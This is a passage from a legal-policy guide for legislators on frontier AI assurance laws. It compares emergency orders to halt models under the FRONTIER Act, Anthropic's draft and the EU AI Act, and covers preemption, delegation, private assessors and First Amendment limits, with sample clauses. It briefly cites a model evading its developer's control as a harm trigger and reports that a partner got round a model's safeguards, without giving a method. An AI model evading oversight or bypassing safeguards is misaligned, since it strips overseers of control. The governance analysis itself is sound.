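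Breaking an order carries a fine of up to $10 million a day, which may not deter a rich developer. If the suspended model would earn $40 million a day, the developer loses four times as much by obeying as it would by paying the maximum fine. The other sanctions are therefore more important. A court must order compliance if someone has broken the order or is about to. Anyone who wilfully breaks it faces up to ten years in prison and a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation.

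The Secretary must send each order, with the reasons for it, to four congressional committees within three days: the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Judiciary Committee of each chamber. The Secretary must also notify them within seven days of an order ending and send them a general report at least twice a year. The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift orders, with redactions, but doesn't have to publish provisional orders. In a country where committees cease to exist before an election, the clause should name someone else to receive the notice.

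None of these notices covers the case where the Secretary ignores an IVO's warning. The bill requires the IVO to refer an imminent risk "for consideration", but does not require the Secretary to reply or tell Congress. State attorneys general who have opted in would receive the referral but could not issue an emergency order. A parliament should require the minister to report every referral, and the decision on it, to the committee within a few days.

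### Who should be able to stop a model

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. The draft sets the same harm thresholds as the FRONTIER Act, $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously hurt. But according to CNA, Anthropic's draft only covers danger from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, while the FRONTIER Act has a longer list that includes chemical and nuclear weapons. CNA quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who considers Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

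Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission can also request safeguards if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. Article 101 allows it to fine a developer that does not comply with these requests. Under the Center for AI Policy's model bill, described earlier, a model would instead need a permit before it could start.

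| Route | Who decides | When the model stops | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | On service of the order | After 45 days, or 90 days if final and not renewed |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, if Commerce applies | When the judge orders it | As the judge decides |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | When the developer complies | No fixed period in the article |
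| Center for AI Policy's bill | Permit authority | It cannot lawfully start without a permit | When the authority grants a permit |
| ARI's blueprint | Named senior official, then a court | At once | After 72 hours, unless the government has gone to court |

Requiring a permit is the quickest protection against an unreleased model, since the authority can withhold it. It does less about a weakness discovered after release, so the Center for AI Policy's bill also includes emergency powers. For a model already in use, an executive order is fastest. A judge can often hear an urgent application within a day, but officials first have to turn technical evidence into a case the judge can follow. Article 93 seems the slowest route, because the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before making its request, and the article sets no deadline for that dialogue.

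How much speed matters depends on the risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe in the next fifty days, spread evenly over that period, and stopping it would cost its users and developer $40 million a day. Each day spent waiting for a judge then carries an expected loss of $200 million, five times the cost of stopping the model. But if officials have overestimated the chance tenfold, the expected loss is only $20 million a day and the order does more harm than good. This favours letting an official act first and having a judge check the estimate within days.

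The FRONTIER Act's check on such estimates is weak. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making the finding for a final order, but only if the Secretary has published methods that bear on it, so a Secretary who publishes no methods can skip the assessment. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, the technical official, but can ignore the advice. A parliament could require a technical assessment for every final order and have the adviser's opinion sent to the committee with it.

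Washington's June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, issued only days after the models' launch, shows how quickly an executive can act. *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that officials said a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was but complied. The Commerce Department lifted its export controls on 30 June, and neither side explained what technical changes had led to the decision. With no published finding, outsiders can't judge whether the shutdown prevented any harm, though it was expensive for Anthropic and critics said it gave Chinese developers time to catch up.

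The June order also came four months after the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon, according to CNA. That explains why Anthropic would prefer a judge to make the decision, though it doesn't prove that the order was retaliation. Anthropic's draft forbids any other department, agency or officer to suspend a model. The FRONTIER Act's equivalent binds even the president, but covers only action taken wholly or substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A government could try to avoid that restriction by giving another reason, such as the national security concerns that the administration cited in June.

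Permits are even easier to misuse, because an official can harm a company by not answering. Washington has already come close to an informal permit system. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave access only to a small group of partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". ARI says the administration regularly prevents releases using unspecified criteria. A parliament that chooses permits should publish the criteria, require written reasons for a refusal and set a deadline for decisions, with the limited extensions discussed earlier if the authority is short of assessors.

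Governments can also misuse the power to order a stop by not using it against a company they favour. Anthropic's draft does not prevent this, since the judge can act only if the Commerce Department applies. The Commission is further removed from any one national government, though it might hesitate if the US threatened trade retaliation. Requiring ministers to tell a committee about warnings they have rejected would make favouritism harder to hide.

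ARI's combination of an immediate order and quick court control is the best starting point for most parliaments. The government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to keep the order in force, and the order would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. A clause on these lines could read:

> (1) [Named official] may order a developer to suspend or restrict a frontier model if the evidence shows a serious risk that it will cause a catastrophe before [name of court] could decide an application.
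> (2) The order lapses after [72] hours unless [named official] has applied to the court to extend it. The order also lapses if the court has not ruled within [14] days of the application.
> (3) [Named official] must send the order and the evidence for it to [name of committee] within [3] days.

Support for a power to halt models extends beyond safety campaigners. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of American business leaders, has called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Businesses that depend on AI may prefer a known procedure to an unexplained shutdown like the one in June.

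### When the weights are public or the developer is abroad

An emergency order works well when the developer runs the model on its own computers and customers reach it over the internet, because the developer can switch the model off for everyone. Once the weights are public, the order can only stop the developer from distributing more copies.

The FRONTIER Act's suspension orders appear to go further, but they bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order applies to modified versions of the model, such as retrained, compressed or merged ones. It also covers a new model trained largely on the suspended model's outputs after the order takes effect. Someone who downloaded the weights and retrains them independently is not bound, even though the order nominally covers the retrained model.

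A parliament could let the regulator order websites to remove a model's weights and cloud companies to stop running the model. That would make casual use harder, but it could not replace an assessment before publication. The FRONTIER Act treats the release of weights as a possible substantial modification, which requires a public risk report no later than the release. A report published with the weights leaves no time to act on it before they are released. The law should require the developer to send the regulator an assessment of the planned release at least [60] days in advance. This wait may frustrate researchers who rely on open models, so the regulator should be able to shorten it when the assessment shows little danger.

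A regulator can stop a foreign developer's sales in its own country by serving an order on the developer's local representative and on the app stores and cloud companies that supply the model there. The FRONTIER Act would allow orders limited to particular users or purposes, so hospitals could keep using the model for medical records while they switched to another, even after everyone else had lost access. However, a small country can't stop training at a laboratory in California. Its regulator should have a duty to send its evidence to the developer's home government, and the power to include confidential reports.

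Someone also has to confirm that the model is off. Section 8 does not require an inspection after an order, and the Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment only from very large developers. The order should therefore name an assessor and give it access to the developer's logs, including those covering internal use.

### Whether a clean assessment should protect the developer

The FRONTIER Act does not reduce a developer's liability after a favourable assessment, and it leaves generally applicable state laws in place. A person injured by a model could still sue the developer for negligence. ARI would expressly provide that no examination creates immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability.

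The argument for some protection is that a developer that corrected every weakness deserves better treatment than one that ignored its assessor. Ordinary negligence law can already distinguish between them, because the first developer can show the court what it did. Protection is more useful in a voluntary scheme such as California's SB 813, where developers need a reason to hire an assessor. Even there, an audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

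Giving favourable reports a stronger legal effect would make assessments less reliable. If a favourable report protected a developer from $2 billion in damages, the developer would have a strong incentive to find a lenient assessor and show it as little as possible. If the IVO were also immune, as the FRONTIER Act provides, victims might have nobody to sue. Developers also usually know more than assessors, and an accurate report may be wrong within months.

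A court should be able to consider the assessment in both directions:

> In proceedings about harm caused by a frontier model, a court may take an assessment report into account. A favourable finding does not by itself prove that the developer took reasonable care. A developer's unexplained failure to make a recommended correction may be evidence of a lack of reasonable care.

The last sentence would give developers a financial reason to make corrections before the regulator orders them. It would also give them a reason to press assessors to make fewer recommendations, so the provision works best where the regulator chooses the assessor.

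Developers need protection when they obey an emergency order. A company that switches off a model within an hour may break hundreds of customer contracts. It should not have to compensate those customers for the interruption unless its own breach of the Act led to the order. A company that feared such claims might wait for legal advice before complying.

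## Who may make the rules: competence, delegation and procedure

A court can strike down an assurance law even if the duties it imposes are sensible. The wrong legislature may have passed it, or the law may leave too much to a minister or give public power to a private firm. In some countries the law can also fail because the wrong person introduced it or because parliament did not consult the public.

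### Which legislature has the power

In the United States, Congress can legislate under its power over interstate and foreign commerce. A developer that sells a model online to customers in every state is plainly engaged in such commerce. The FRONTIER Act text from the US House of Representatives also covers models that a company uses only internally. It regulates developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", so the company's business as a whole provides the link to commerce. According to MBHB's *Constitutional Collision*, the White House's March 2026 legislative framework calls AI development an "inherently interstate phenomenon" and leaves states more freedom over how people use AI.

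Federal law can displace state law, an effect American lawyers call preemption. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still regulate businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, set rules for their own purchases, and enforce general laws that do not target AI developers. The Office of Rep. Trahan names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the section targets.

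The word "new" is ambiguous. If it means "adopted after this Act", all three of those laws would remain in force because they have already been enacted. If it means "additional to federal duties", they would mostly be displaced. The ban on states "enforcing" such laws and the sponsors' summary both support the second reading. A federal country borrowing the clause should name the laws it displaces or give a cutoff date, so that courts do not have to guess.

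Section 9 also displaces state rules in cases where the Act imposes none of its own. It protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, but the Act's duties apply only above 10²⁶ operations. The laboratory in the scope example that trained an equally capable model with 6×10²⁵ operations would have no duties under federal law, and no state could require it to undergo an audit for catastrophic risk.

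Timing creates another gap. If Congress enacted the bill on 1 January 2027, section 9 would apply at once, but developers would have until 1 January 2028 to publish a federal safety framework and hire a compliance auditor. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise welcomed the bill, asked that state laws remain until their federal replacements are ready, in a statement that Capitol Releases reposted. One sentence would close both gaps:

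> This section displaces a state duty only for a developer that owes an equivalent duty under this Act, and only from the date on which the developer must comply with that equivalent duty.

Section 9 has no expiry date, but an earlier draft of the federal law included one. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the June draft's audit duties and its freeze on state laws would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Giving both the same expiry date is sensible, because federal audits could not then lapse while the ban on state audits continued.

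Lori Trahan has since proposed a rule more generous to states. Her outline of 19 November would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one, but she has not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that this approach, known as floor preemption, leaves open who decides whether a state law is "more protective".

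Illinois shows why that is difficult. Its audit covers some developers that the federal audit would miss, such as a rich industrial group that spends less than $1 billion on AI, but its law is weaker in that it requires no adequacy assessment. A court comparing whole statutes would have to decide which difference matters more. A parliament could avoid this comparison by keeping a state duty in force whenever a developer can obey both state and federal law.

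Developers might then pay for two audits of the same conduct. The trade group CCIA estimates that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws generally, so it is little help in estimating what a second audit would cost a handful of frontier developers. Requiring each regulator to accept the other's report where the two audits overlap would remove most of the duplication.

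### How Congress may displace state law

The Supreme Court held in *New York v. United States* and *Printz v. United States* that Congress cannot make state legislatures regulate or state officers enforce a federal scheme. It added in *Murphy v. NCAA* that Congress cannot forbid a state to pass a law. Section 9 begins "no State ... may adopt or enforce", which looks like such a ban.

Riggs, in *Moratoria After Murphy*, argues that this wording does not make the clause unconstitutional. The Court in *Murphy* asked whether the federal law imposed duties on private parties or gave them rights, whatever its wording. A ban on state airline rules, for example, gives airlines a right to operate free of those rules. Riggs thinks Congress could even displace state AI laws without setting any federal standard, although he considers that a bad idea. He was a law student when he wrote this, and no court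 has ruled on such an AI statute. Section 9 is easier to defend than a bare ban because the rest of the Act regulates developers directly. Riggs also suggests safer wording, which would make people immune from liability under the displaced laws instead of addressing the states.

The same cases probably explain why the FRONTIER Act lets state attorneys general opt in to receiving reports. Requiring them to process the reports could violate the rule in *Printz*.

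Section 9 is also much narrower than the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that the Senate removed from a budget bill on 1 July 2025, by 99 votes to 1. The moratorium would have covered nearly any state law regulating AI models or systems. The Institute for Law & AI contrasts it with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which displaced state laws on airlines' rates, routes and services but not every state law about aeroplanes. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the Senate vote a clear rejection of federal efforts to impose a moratorium.

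President Trump has tried to reach a similar result without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funding. According to the Harvard Law Review, the order relies on litigation, policy statements and money instead of a statute that clearly displaces state law. Until a court rules or Congress legislates, a developer cannot safely rely on the order to ignore a state audit duty.

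### Australia, Canada and the European Union

Australia's Parliament has no general power over technology, but section 51(xx) of the Constitution lets it make laws about foreign corporations and about trading or financial corporations formed in Australia. The High Court read this power broadly in the *Work Choices* case of 2006, when it upheld national employment rules for such companies. An assurance duty on companies that develop or sell frontier models should therefore survive a constitutional challenge.

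The corporations power does not cover partnerships or individuals, and whether it covers a university could depend on how much trading the university does. A drafter can add other constitutional grounds, including the powers over interstate and overseas trade and over telecommunications. The Act should state that each ground operates separately, so that the main duty still applies if one of them fails. Under section 109 of the Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over an inconsistent state law, so Australia needs a preemption clause mainly to explain which state laws may remain in force.

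Canada's Parliament has two possible routes to legislating on frontier AI. One is its power over matters of national concern, which the Supreme Court accepted in 2021 as a basis for minimum national standards for carbon pricing. The matter must be single, distinctive and indivisible, and provinces must be unable to deal with it alone. A law on "artificial intelligence" would probably be too broad. Minimum standards against catastrophic risks from frontier models would be more likely to qualify, because one province's failure to act could expose people in all the others.

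The second route is the criminal-law power, which requires a prohibition, a penalty and a proper purpose such as public safety. In 2020 the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on forcing people to take genetic tests or disclose the results, but only by five votes to four. A Canadian drafter using this power should start with an offence, such as releasing a frontier model without a current assessment, and attach the assessor rules to it. A scheme that mainly licensed and managed an industry would look less like criminal law.

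National parliaments in the European Union have much less room to legislate. According to its first recital, the AI Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act allows it. Article 88 gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the duties of providers of general-purpose models. A national law requiring yearly audits of those providers would therefore probably conflict with EU law. Member states can still protect national security and adopt rules more favourable to workers. Even where they may legislate, they must usually notify the Commission of draft technical rules for online services and wait three months before adopting them. National courts can refuse to apply a rule that the government should have notified but did not.

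### The case for delegation and the reply to it

Few legislatures could update a test method by passing a new Act every time the technology changed. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) argues that a frontier AI bill should let competent and well-resourced authorities settle most technical details, such as thresholds, requirements, access to models, evaluation metrics and reporting formats. It also proposes introducing the law in stages, so that officials can learn from each one. It advises against writing existing voluntary commitments into an Act, partly because some do not translate easily into binding duties.

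The argument for leaving details to regulations is persuasive for metrics and reporting formats. "Requirements" and "access to models" are different, because they determine what the state can make a company do and whose secrets it can read. If a bill left those to regulations, MPs would be voting on a law without knowing what it required.

British parliamentarians call this a skeleton bill. In November 2021 two House of Lords committees complained that governments were using such bills to settle policy later, with far less scrutiny. Members of either House can normally accept or reject regulations but not amend them, so an MP who objects to one paragraph can only block it by voting against the whole set. The House of Commons last rejected a set of regulations in 1979.

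Who receives the power also matters. The Tony Blair Institute wants AISI to remain a technical adviser and thinks a new regulator may eventually be needed, but it reports debate about when to create one and whether ministers should have interim powers. Until a regulator exists, the "competent authority" could be a minister. The institute was writing in September 2024, when it judged that frontier systems posed limited cyber, biological and national-security risks. The incidents of 2026 weaken the case for leaving the basic duties undecided.

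A parliament can answer most of these objections by specifying in the Act itself who owes the duty, which harms it concerns, what right of access the assessor has, who can order a correction, and how large the penalty can be. Regulations can then set the test methods and report formats and adjust the computing threshold.

### Constitutional limits on delegation

Germany's constitution limits how the legislature can delegate rule-making. Article 80 of the Basic Law requires an Act that authorises regulations to specify the content, purpose and extent of the power. The Act can give the power only to the federal government, a federal minister or the state governments, which can pass it on by regulation if the Act permits. Every regulation must cite its legal basis.

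A clause saying that "the minister may make rules for the safety of frontier AI" would fail this test, because nobody could predict what the rules might contain. A power to set the number of operations above which a developer must obtain an assessment, in order to cover models that could cause mass casualties, would be much more likely to pass. A foreign clause that gives rule-making power directly to a technical agency would need redrafting, because Article 80 does not let the Act do that.

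American courts apply a looser test, under which Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The leading recent case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), concerned the Universal Service Fund, which telecommunications companies pay into. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set the contribution rate with help from a private company, the Universal Service Administrative Company. A federal appeals court called the contributions a "misbegotten tax", according to SCOTUSblog. The US Supreme Court reversed that court's decision by six votes to three.

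The test still has some force. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC’s Universal Service Fund* explains that Congress must set out the policy an agency has to pursue and the limits of its power clearly enough for courts and the public to tell whether the agency has obeyed. How much discretion the agency may have depends on how much power Congress has granted.

The FRONTIER Act's power to raise its coverage thresholds should easily pass the American test for delegation, because the bill specifies which models and developers the thresholds should cover and which factors the Under Secretary should consider. The power to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks also comes with a list of subjects. The standard for IVO licences is harder to defend, because it rests on a loosely defined comparison of benefits and catastrophic risk. An American court would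 probably still find a guiding principle in that comparison, because the test is lenient, but a German court might not.

Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, identifies the major questions doctrine as another limit on American agencies. Under this doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power expressly includes suspension orders. A vague power to "take measures for AI safety" would be a poor basis for shutting down a model that millions of people use.

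### Safeguards that fit in the clause

British lawyers call a power to amend an Act by regulations a "Henry VIII power". Ministers need such a power to change a threshold written in an Act. The usual objection to these powers is strongest when ministers could rewrite any provision, and much weaker when they could change only one number within fixed limits. Putting the number in regulations from the start would avoid the need for a Henry VIII power, but would give Parliament less control unless the Act also set the limits.

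Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend the 10²⁵ threshold as technology develops, without a new Act. Article 97 limits this power. It lasts five years and renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects. Either can revoke the power at any time, and either can block an amendment within three months, or six if it asks for more time.

Australia uses a similar veto. Either House of its Parliament can usually disallow regulations, and most regulations expire after about ten years. The United States cannot copy these vetoes directly, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that to change people's legal rights, Congress must pass a measure through both chambers and present it to the president. An American drafter can still require reports to committees, advance publication and an expiry date.

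For a Westminster parliament, the threshold power could look like this:

> (1) [Minister] may by regulations change the computing threshold in section [x] to a number between [10²⁵] and [10²⁷] operations.
> (2) Before making regulations, [Minister] must publish written advice from [name of technical body] on which models the new threshold would cover and what risks those models present.
> (3) [Minister] must send the draft to [name of committee] at least [60] days before asking [each House] to approve it, and must respond publicly to the committee's recommendations.
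> (4) Regulations have no effect until [each House] approves them.
> (5) This power expires [five] years after this section comes into force, but the threshold then in force continues.

Paragraph (3) matters more than the vote in paragraph (4). Governments with a majority almost never lose such votes, but a minister may still change a draft after a committee finds a mistake in it. Sixty days could be too long if a more efficient training method suddenly put a dangerous model below the threshold. The regulator's power to designate a particular model, as in the EU, would cover that case without weakening the safeguards on the general rule.

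### Whether a private assessor can hold public power

American courts have long objected to laws that let private parties regulate their competitors. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statutory scheme that let producers of two-thirds of the coal, together with representatives of most miners, fix maximum working hours for the whole industry. The Court objected partly because the scheme let some companies impose costs on unwilling rivals.

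Gibson Dunn explains that the contribution to the Universal Service Fund survived because USAC, a private company, only made recommendations and the FCC kept the power to decide. Ballotpedia also describes USAC's role as advisory. The case is useful for parliaments that want developers to pay compulsory fees into a pooled fund for assessors. A private administrator can calculate the fees and propose an assessor, but a public authority should set the fees and approve the appointment.

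The European Court of Justice took a similar position in *Meroni* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let bodies set up under Belgian private law run a financial scheme for scrap metal. The court held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers under strict supervision, but not wide discretion over economic policy. In 2014 the court applied the rule less strictly to an EU agency that could restrict short selling, and upheld the power because the legislation defined it closely. Independent experts who evaluate a model for the Commission under the AI Act are less of a problem under this rule, because the Commission decides what to do with their findings.

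In German law, a statute can entrust a private person with public authority, an arrangement called *Beleihung*. The engineers who decide whether a car passes its official inspection work on this basis. The state must supervise the work and usually has to compensate people harmed by a breach of official duty. Article 33(4) of the Basic Law reserves the regular exercise of sovereign power, as a rule, for public servants. A German statute might therefore let a private assessor make some binding decisions about AI models, but the government would need to justify the arrangement and could be liable for mistakes.

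Calling an assessor's report an "opinion" does not settle whether the assessor has public power. The legal effect of an unfavourable report depends on the wording around it:

| Duty in the clause | Effect of an unfavourable report | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer must publish the report | Customers and officials learn of the problem | Nobody, under this clause |
| Regulator may order a correction after considering the report | The regulator decides whether to act | Regulator |
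| Developer must hold a favourable report before selling | Sales cannot begin or must stop | Assessor |
| Developer must carry out every recommendation | The developer must change the model or its practices | Assessor, by recommending withdrawal |

The FRONTIER Act's adequacy assessment resembles the first row. Only the Secretary of Commerce can order a stop, so the IVO's role remains advisory under *Consumers' Research*.

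A condition of sale needs more care. If a developer only has to hold a current assessment, whatever its conclusion, the assessor cannot veto the product by writing an unfavourable report. If the developer needs a favourable conclusion, the assessor can. The earlier suggestion that a finding should lapse when one of its conditions no longer holds creates a similar risk, since a private assessor could take a model off the market by choosing very strict conditions. A parliament could solve this by adding:

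> An assessor's finding does not by itself prohibit the sale or use of a frontier model. [Name of regulator] may prohibit or restrict the model's sale or use only after making its own decision on the evidence and giving written reasons.

Regulators should read an assessor's recommendation before signing it, because an official who signs every recommendation unread is in effect letting the assessor decide. The Act should require the regulator to have enough technical staff to challenge an assessor's conclusion, which is another reason for a small state to employ a few specialists of its own.

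Even an advisory assessor can end up setting policy if the statute is vague. Kalkar and colleagues argue that lawmakers should decide which systems need independent evaluation, considering factors such as the severity and reversibility of harm. IVOs would apply those criteria but not decide which risks justify regulation. Government minimum standards would keep to that division, but the FRONTIER Act's benefit-risk test does not.

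### Who may introduce the clause

A member of parliament may be free to propose a duty on developers but not to propose a regulator to enforce it. Article 61 of Brazil's Constitution reserves certain bills for the president, including those that create federal ministries or other administrative bodies. Brazil's Supreme Court has accepted that members can propose bills that cost the government money, as long as the bills do not change the structure or functions of executive bodies or civil servants' terms of employment. A law that breaches Article 61 remains unconstitutional even if the president signs it, so a company could challenge it years later.

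Brazil's general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, faced this difficulty. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco's original text left the executive to designate an authority. The version the Senate passed on 10 December 2024 went further and established a national AI governance system, which the data protection authority would coordinate. Critics objected that such provisions had to come from the president. In December 2025 the government sent Congress its own bill on the governance system, which offered a way to avoid the objection.

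The Senate had approved PL 2338/2023, but the bill was not yet law. It was then before the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee had been considering it since 2025. A drafter who wants to use its text should check the Chamber's record for later amendments and votes, and treat the provisions on the regulator separately from those on developers.

Article 40 of the French Constitution is stricter about money, making members' bills and amendments inadmissible if they would reduce public revenue or create or increase public spending. A member can offset lost revenue with a new source of income, but cannot offset new spending this way. Creating an AI regulator would therefore normally need a government bill. A member could more easily propose that developers pay private assessors, or that an existing authority take on a modest extra task its current staff could handle. The AI Act would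 limit the content of either proposal.

Westminster systems apply a similar principle through financial recommendation. In Australia, section 56 of the Constitution requires a message from the Governor-General before either House passes a bill that appropriates public money. Canada has a comparable rule. In both countries the Governor-General acts on ministers' advice, so the government can block a private member's bill that would fund a new regulator.

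In the United Kingdom, the House of Commons' own rules govern spending in private members' bills. Such a bill can include new spending, but the spending clauses cannot proceed in committee until a minister moves a money resolution and the House approves it. In 2018 the Government withheld the resolution for Afzal Khan's bill on parliamentary constituencies after MPs had supported the bill at second reading. The committee met repeatedly but could not consider the bill's clauses. The Government could stall a private member's bill for a new AI regulator in the same way.

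Section 53 of the Australian Constitution does not treat a bill as a tax bill merely because it charges fees for licences or services, so a fee that covers the cost of licensing an assessor should cause little trouble. A levy on all developers to fund assessments, public research and emergency staff looks more like a tax, in which case section 55 would require a separate Act that deals only with taxation.

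One practical solution is to split the proposal into two bills. A member introduces the first, which contains the duty to obtain an assessment, the right of access and the publication rules. The government introduces the second, which provides for the regulator and its budget. The first should not take effect until the second does, because otherwise developers could owe a duty that nobody has the power or money to enforce.

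### Public participation

Article 118 of Kenya's Constitution also requires Parliament to facilitate public participation in its legislative work. Section 59 of South Africa's Constitution places a similar duty on the National Assembly, and section 72 places one on the National Council of Provinces, the second chamber.

South Africa's Constitutional Court has enforced the duty to involve the public in lawmaking even against laws with reasonable aims. In *Doctors for Life* (2006), it found that the National Council of Provinces had not properly consulted the public on two health laws. The court declared them invalid but suspended the order for 18 months so that Parliament could pass them again after proper consultation. Parliament has some choice about how to consult, but people must have a reasonable opportunity to influence the result.

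Kenyan litigation shows how uncertain that standard can be. In July 2024 the Court of Appeal struck down the Finance Act 2023, partly because of inadequate public participation. The Supreme Court restored the Act in October, finding that participation had been adequate. Striking down and then restoring an assurance regime in this way would be expensive, since developers might dismiss their assessors as soon as the first court ruled.

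Meaningful consultation on frontier AI is difficult because few people know what 10²⁶ operations means. A parliament should publish a plain explanation, in the languages people use, of who would owe the duty, what the assessor would see, what the public could read and where any borrowed clause came from. Approval abroad does not replace local participation, because a country's hospitals, banks and civil liberties groups may notice problems that the original drafters never faced.

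Late amendments carry the greatest risk. Suppose the published bill requires developers to disclose an audit, and a committee then adds a power for the regulator to shut models down. People who ignored the disclosure bill might have wanted to comment on the new power. The committee should publish the amendment, allow time for further comments, and record both the comments and members' responses.

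## Rights of developers and the role of the courts

A developer can challenge an assurance law for violating its rights even if parliament had the power to pass the law and followed the right procedure. The developer might argue that the law forces it to speak, makes its staff incriminate themselves, opens its offices to searches or takes its trade secrets. It might also argue that only a judge should be able to fine it or shut down its model. A drafter can answer most of these arguments with a few sentences in the Act, though the right wording differs between countries.

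### Publication duties and the First Amendment

American courts treat a duty to publish information about a product as a regulation of speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that a court might apply:

- Strict scrutiny requires the law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws rarely survive it.
- Intermediate scrutiny, from the *Central Hudson* case, applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
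- The *Zauderer* test is the most lenient. It covers commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial, and most laws pass it.

A developer will therefore argue that its safety report is not commercial speech or that its subject is controversial. *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) strengthened the second argument. In that case, the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that required pregnancy centres to post notices, and it refused to apply *Zauderer* partly because abortion is a controversial subject.

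The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, went further in two cases in 2024. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* it blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they dealt with hate speech, misinformation and similar content. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* it blocked a duty to report on the risks that online products pose to children, because businesses had to give opinions about harmful content. The reports in the second case closely resemble safety frameworks, which also identify dangers and describe the company's response. Those reports went to the state rather than the public, so keeping a report confidential does not remove the First Amendment problem. A frontier AI law is still easier to defend, because judging whether a model can break into a power grid has little to do with judging what children should be allowed to read.

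The first direct test for AI came when xAI challenged California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the March decision by Judge Jesus Bernal, who refused to suspend the law. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. Applying *Central Hudson*, he found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026, and the judges appeared sceptical of the company's case, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI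 companies to reveal their training data?*

A climate case decided nine days before that hearing is more useful to a drafter. The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* reports that in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* the Ninth Circuit, by two votes to one, allowed California to require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. It found that two other reporting duties probably violated the First Amendment. The first covered emissions by suppliers and customers, which the court thought too remote from the company's own business. The second covered climate-related financial risks, which required predictive and subjective judgements about the future.

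Assurance duties can require developers to disclose both facts about their own products, such as how many disguised requests they sent, how many the model refused and who approved the release, and predictions, such as whether the model might contribute to a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act text from the US House of Representatives requires developers to publish the results of any catastrophic risk assessments they conducted under their frameworks. A government lawyer could argue that this only requires them to disclose an existing document, which the *X Corp.* judges suggested a law could do. But the Act also requires large developers to have a framework that covers such assessments, so the document exists partly because of the Act.

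The duty to publish an assessor's report has a different weakness. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has to put the report on its own website even if it thinks the assessor is wrong. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be more cautious about disclosures that undercut a company's own message. A parliament can avoid this dispute by making the regulator the publisher:

> (1) The developer must give [name of regulator] the test results and other facts listed in [Schedule 1].
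> (2) [Name of regulator] must publish the assessor's report on its own website, with any redactions this Act permits and any reply the developer provides.

The regulator would then be speaking for itself. The developer would still have to supply the facts, but those facts would be closer to the emissions data that the Ninth Circuit allowed.

The list in the schedule also helps answer another constitutional objection. xAI complained that AB 2013's phrase "high-level summary" was too vague. Bernal agreed that the phrase alone was not perfectly clear but found that the list of required information after it probably made the duty clear enough. The FRONTIER Act uses the same phrase for summaries of audits and assessments but has no such list, so a drafter should add one.

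### The European proportionality test

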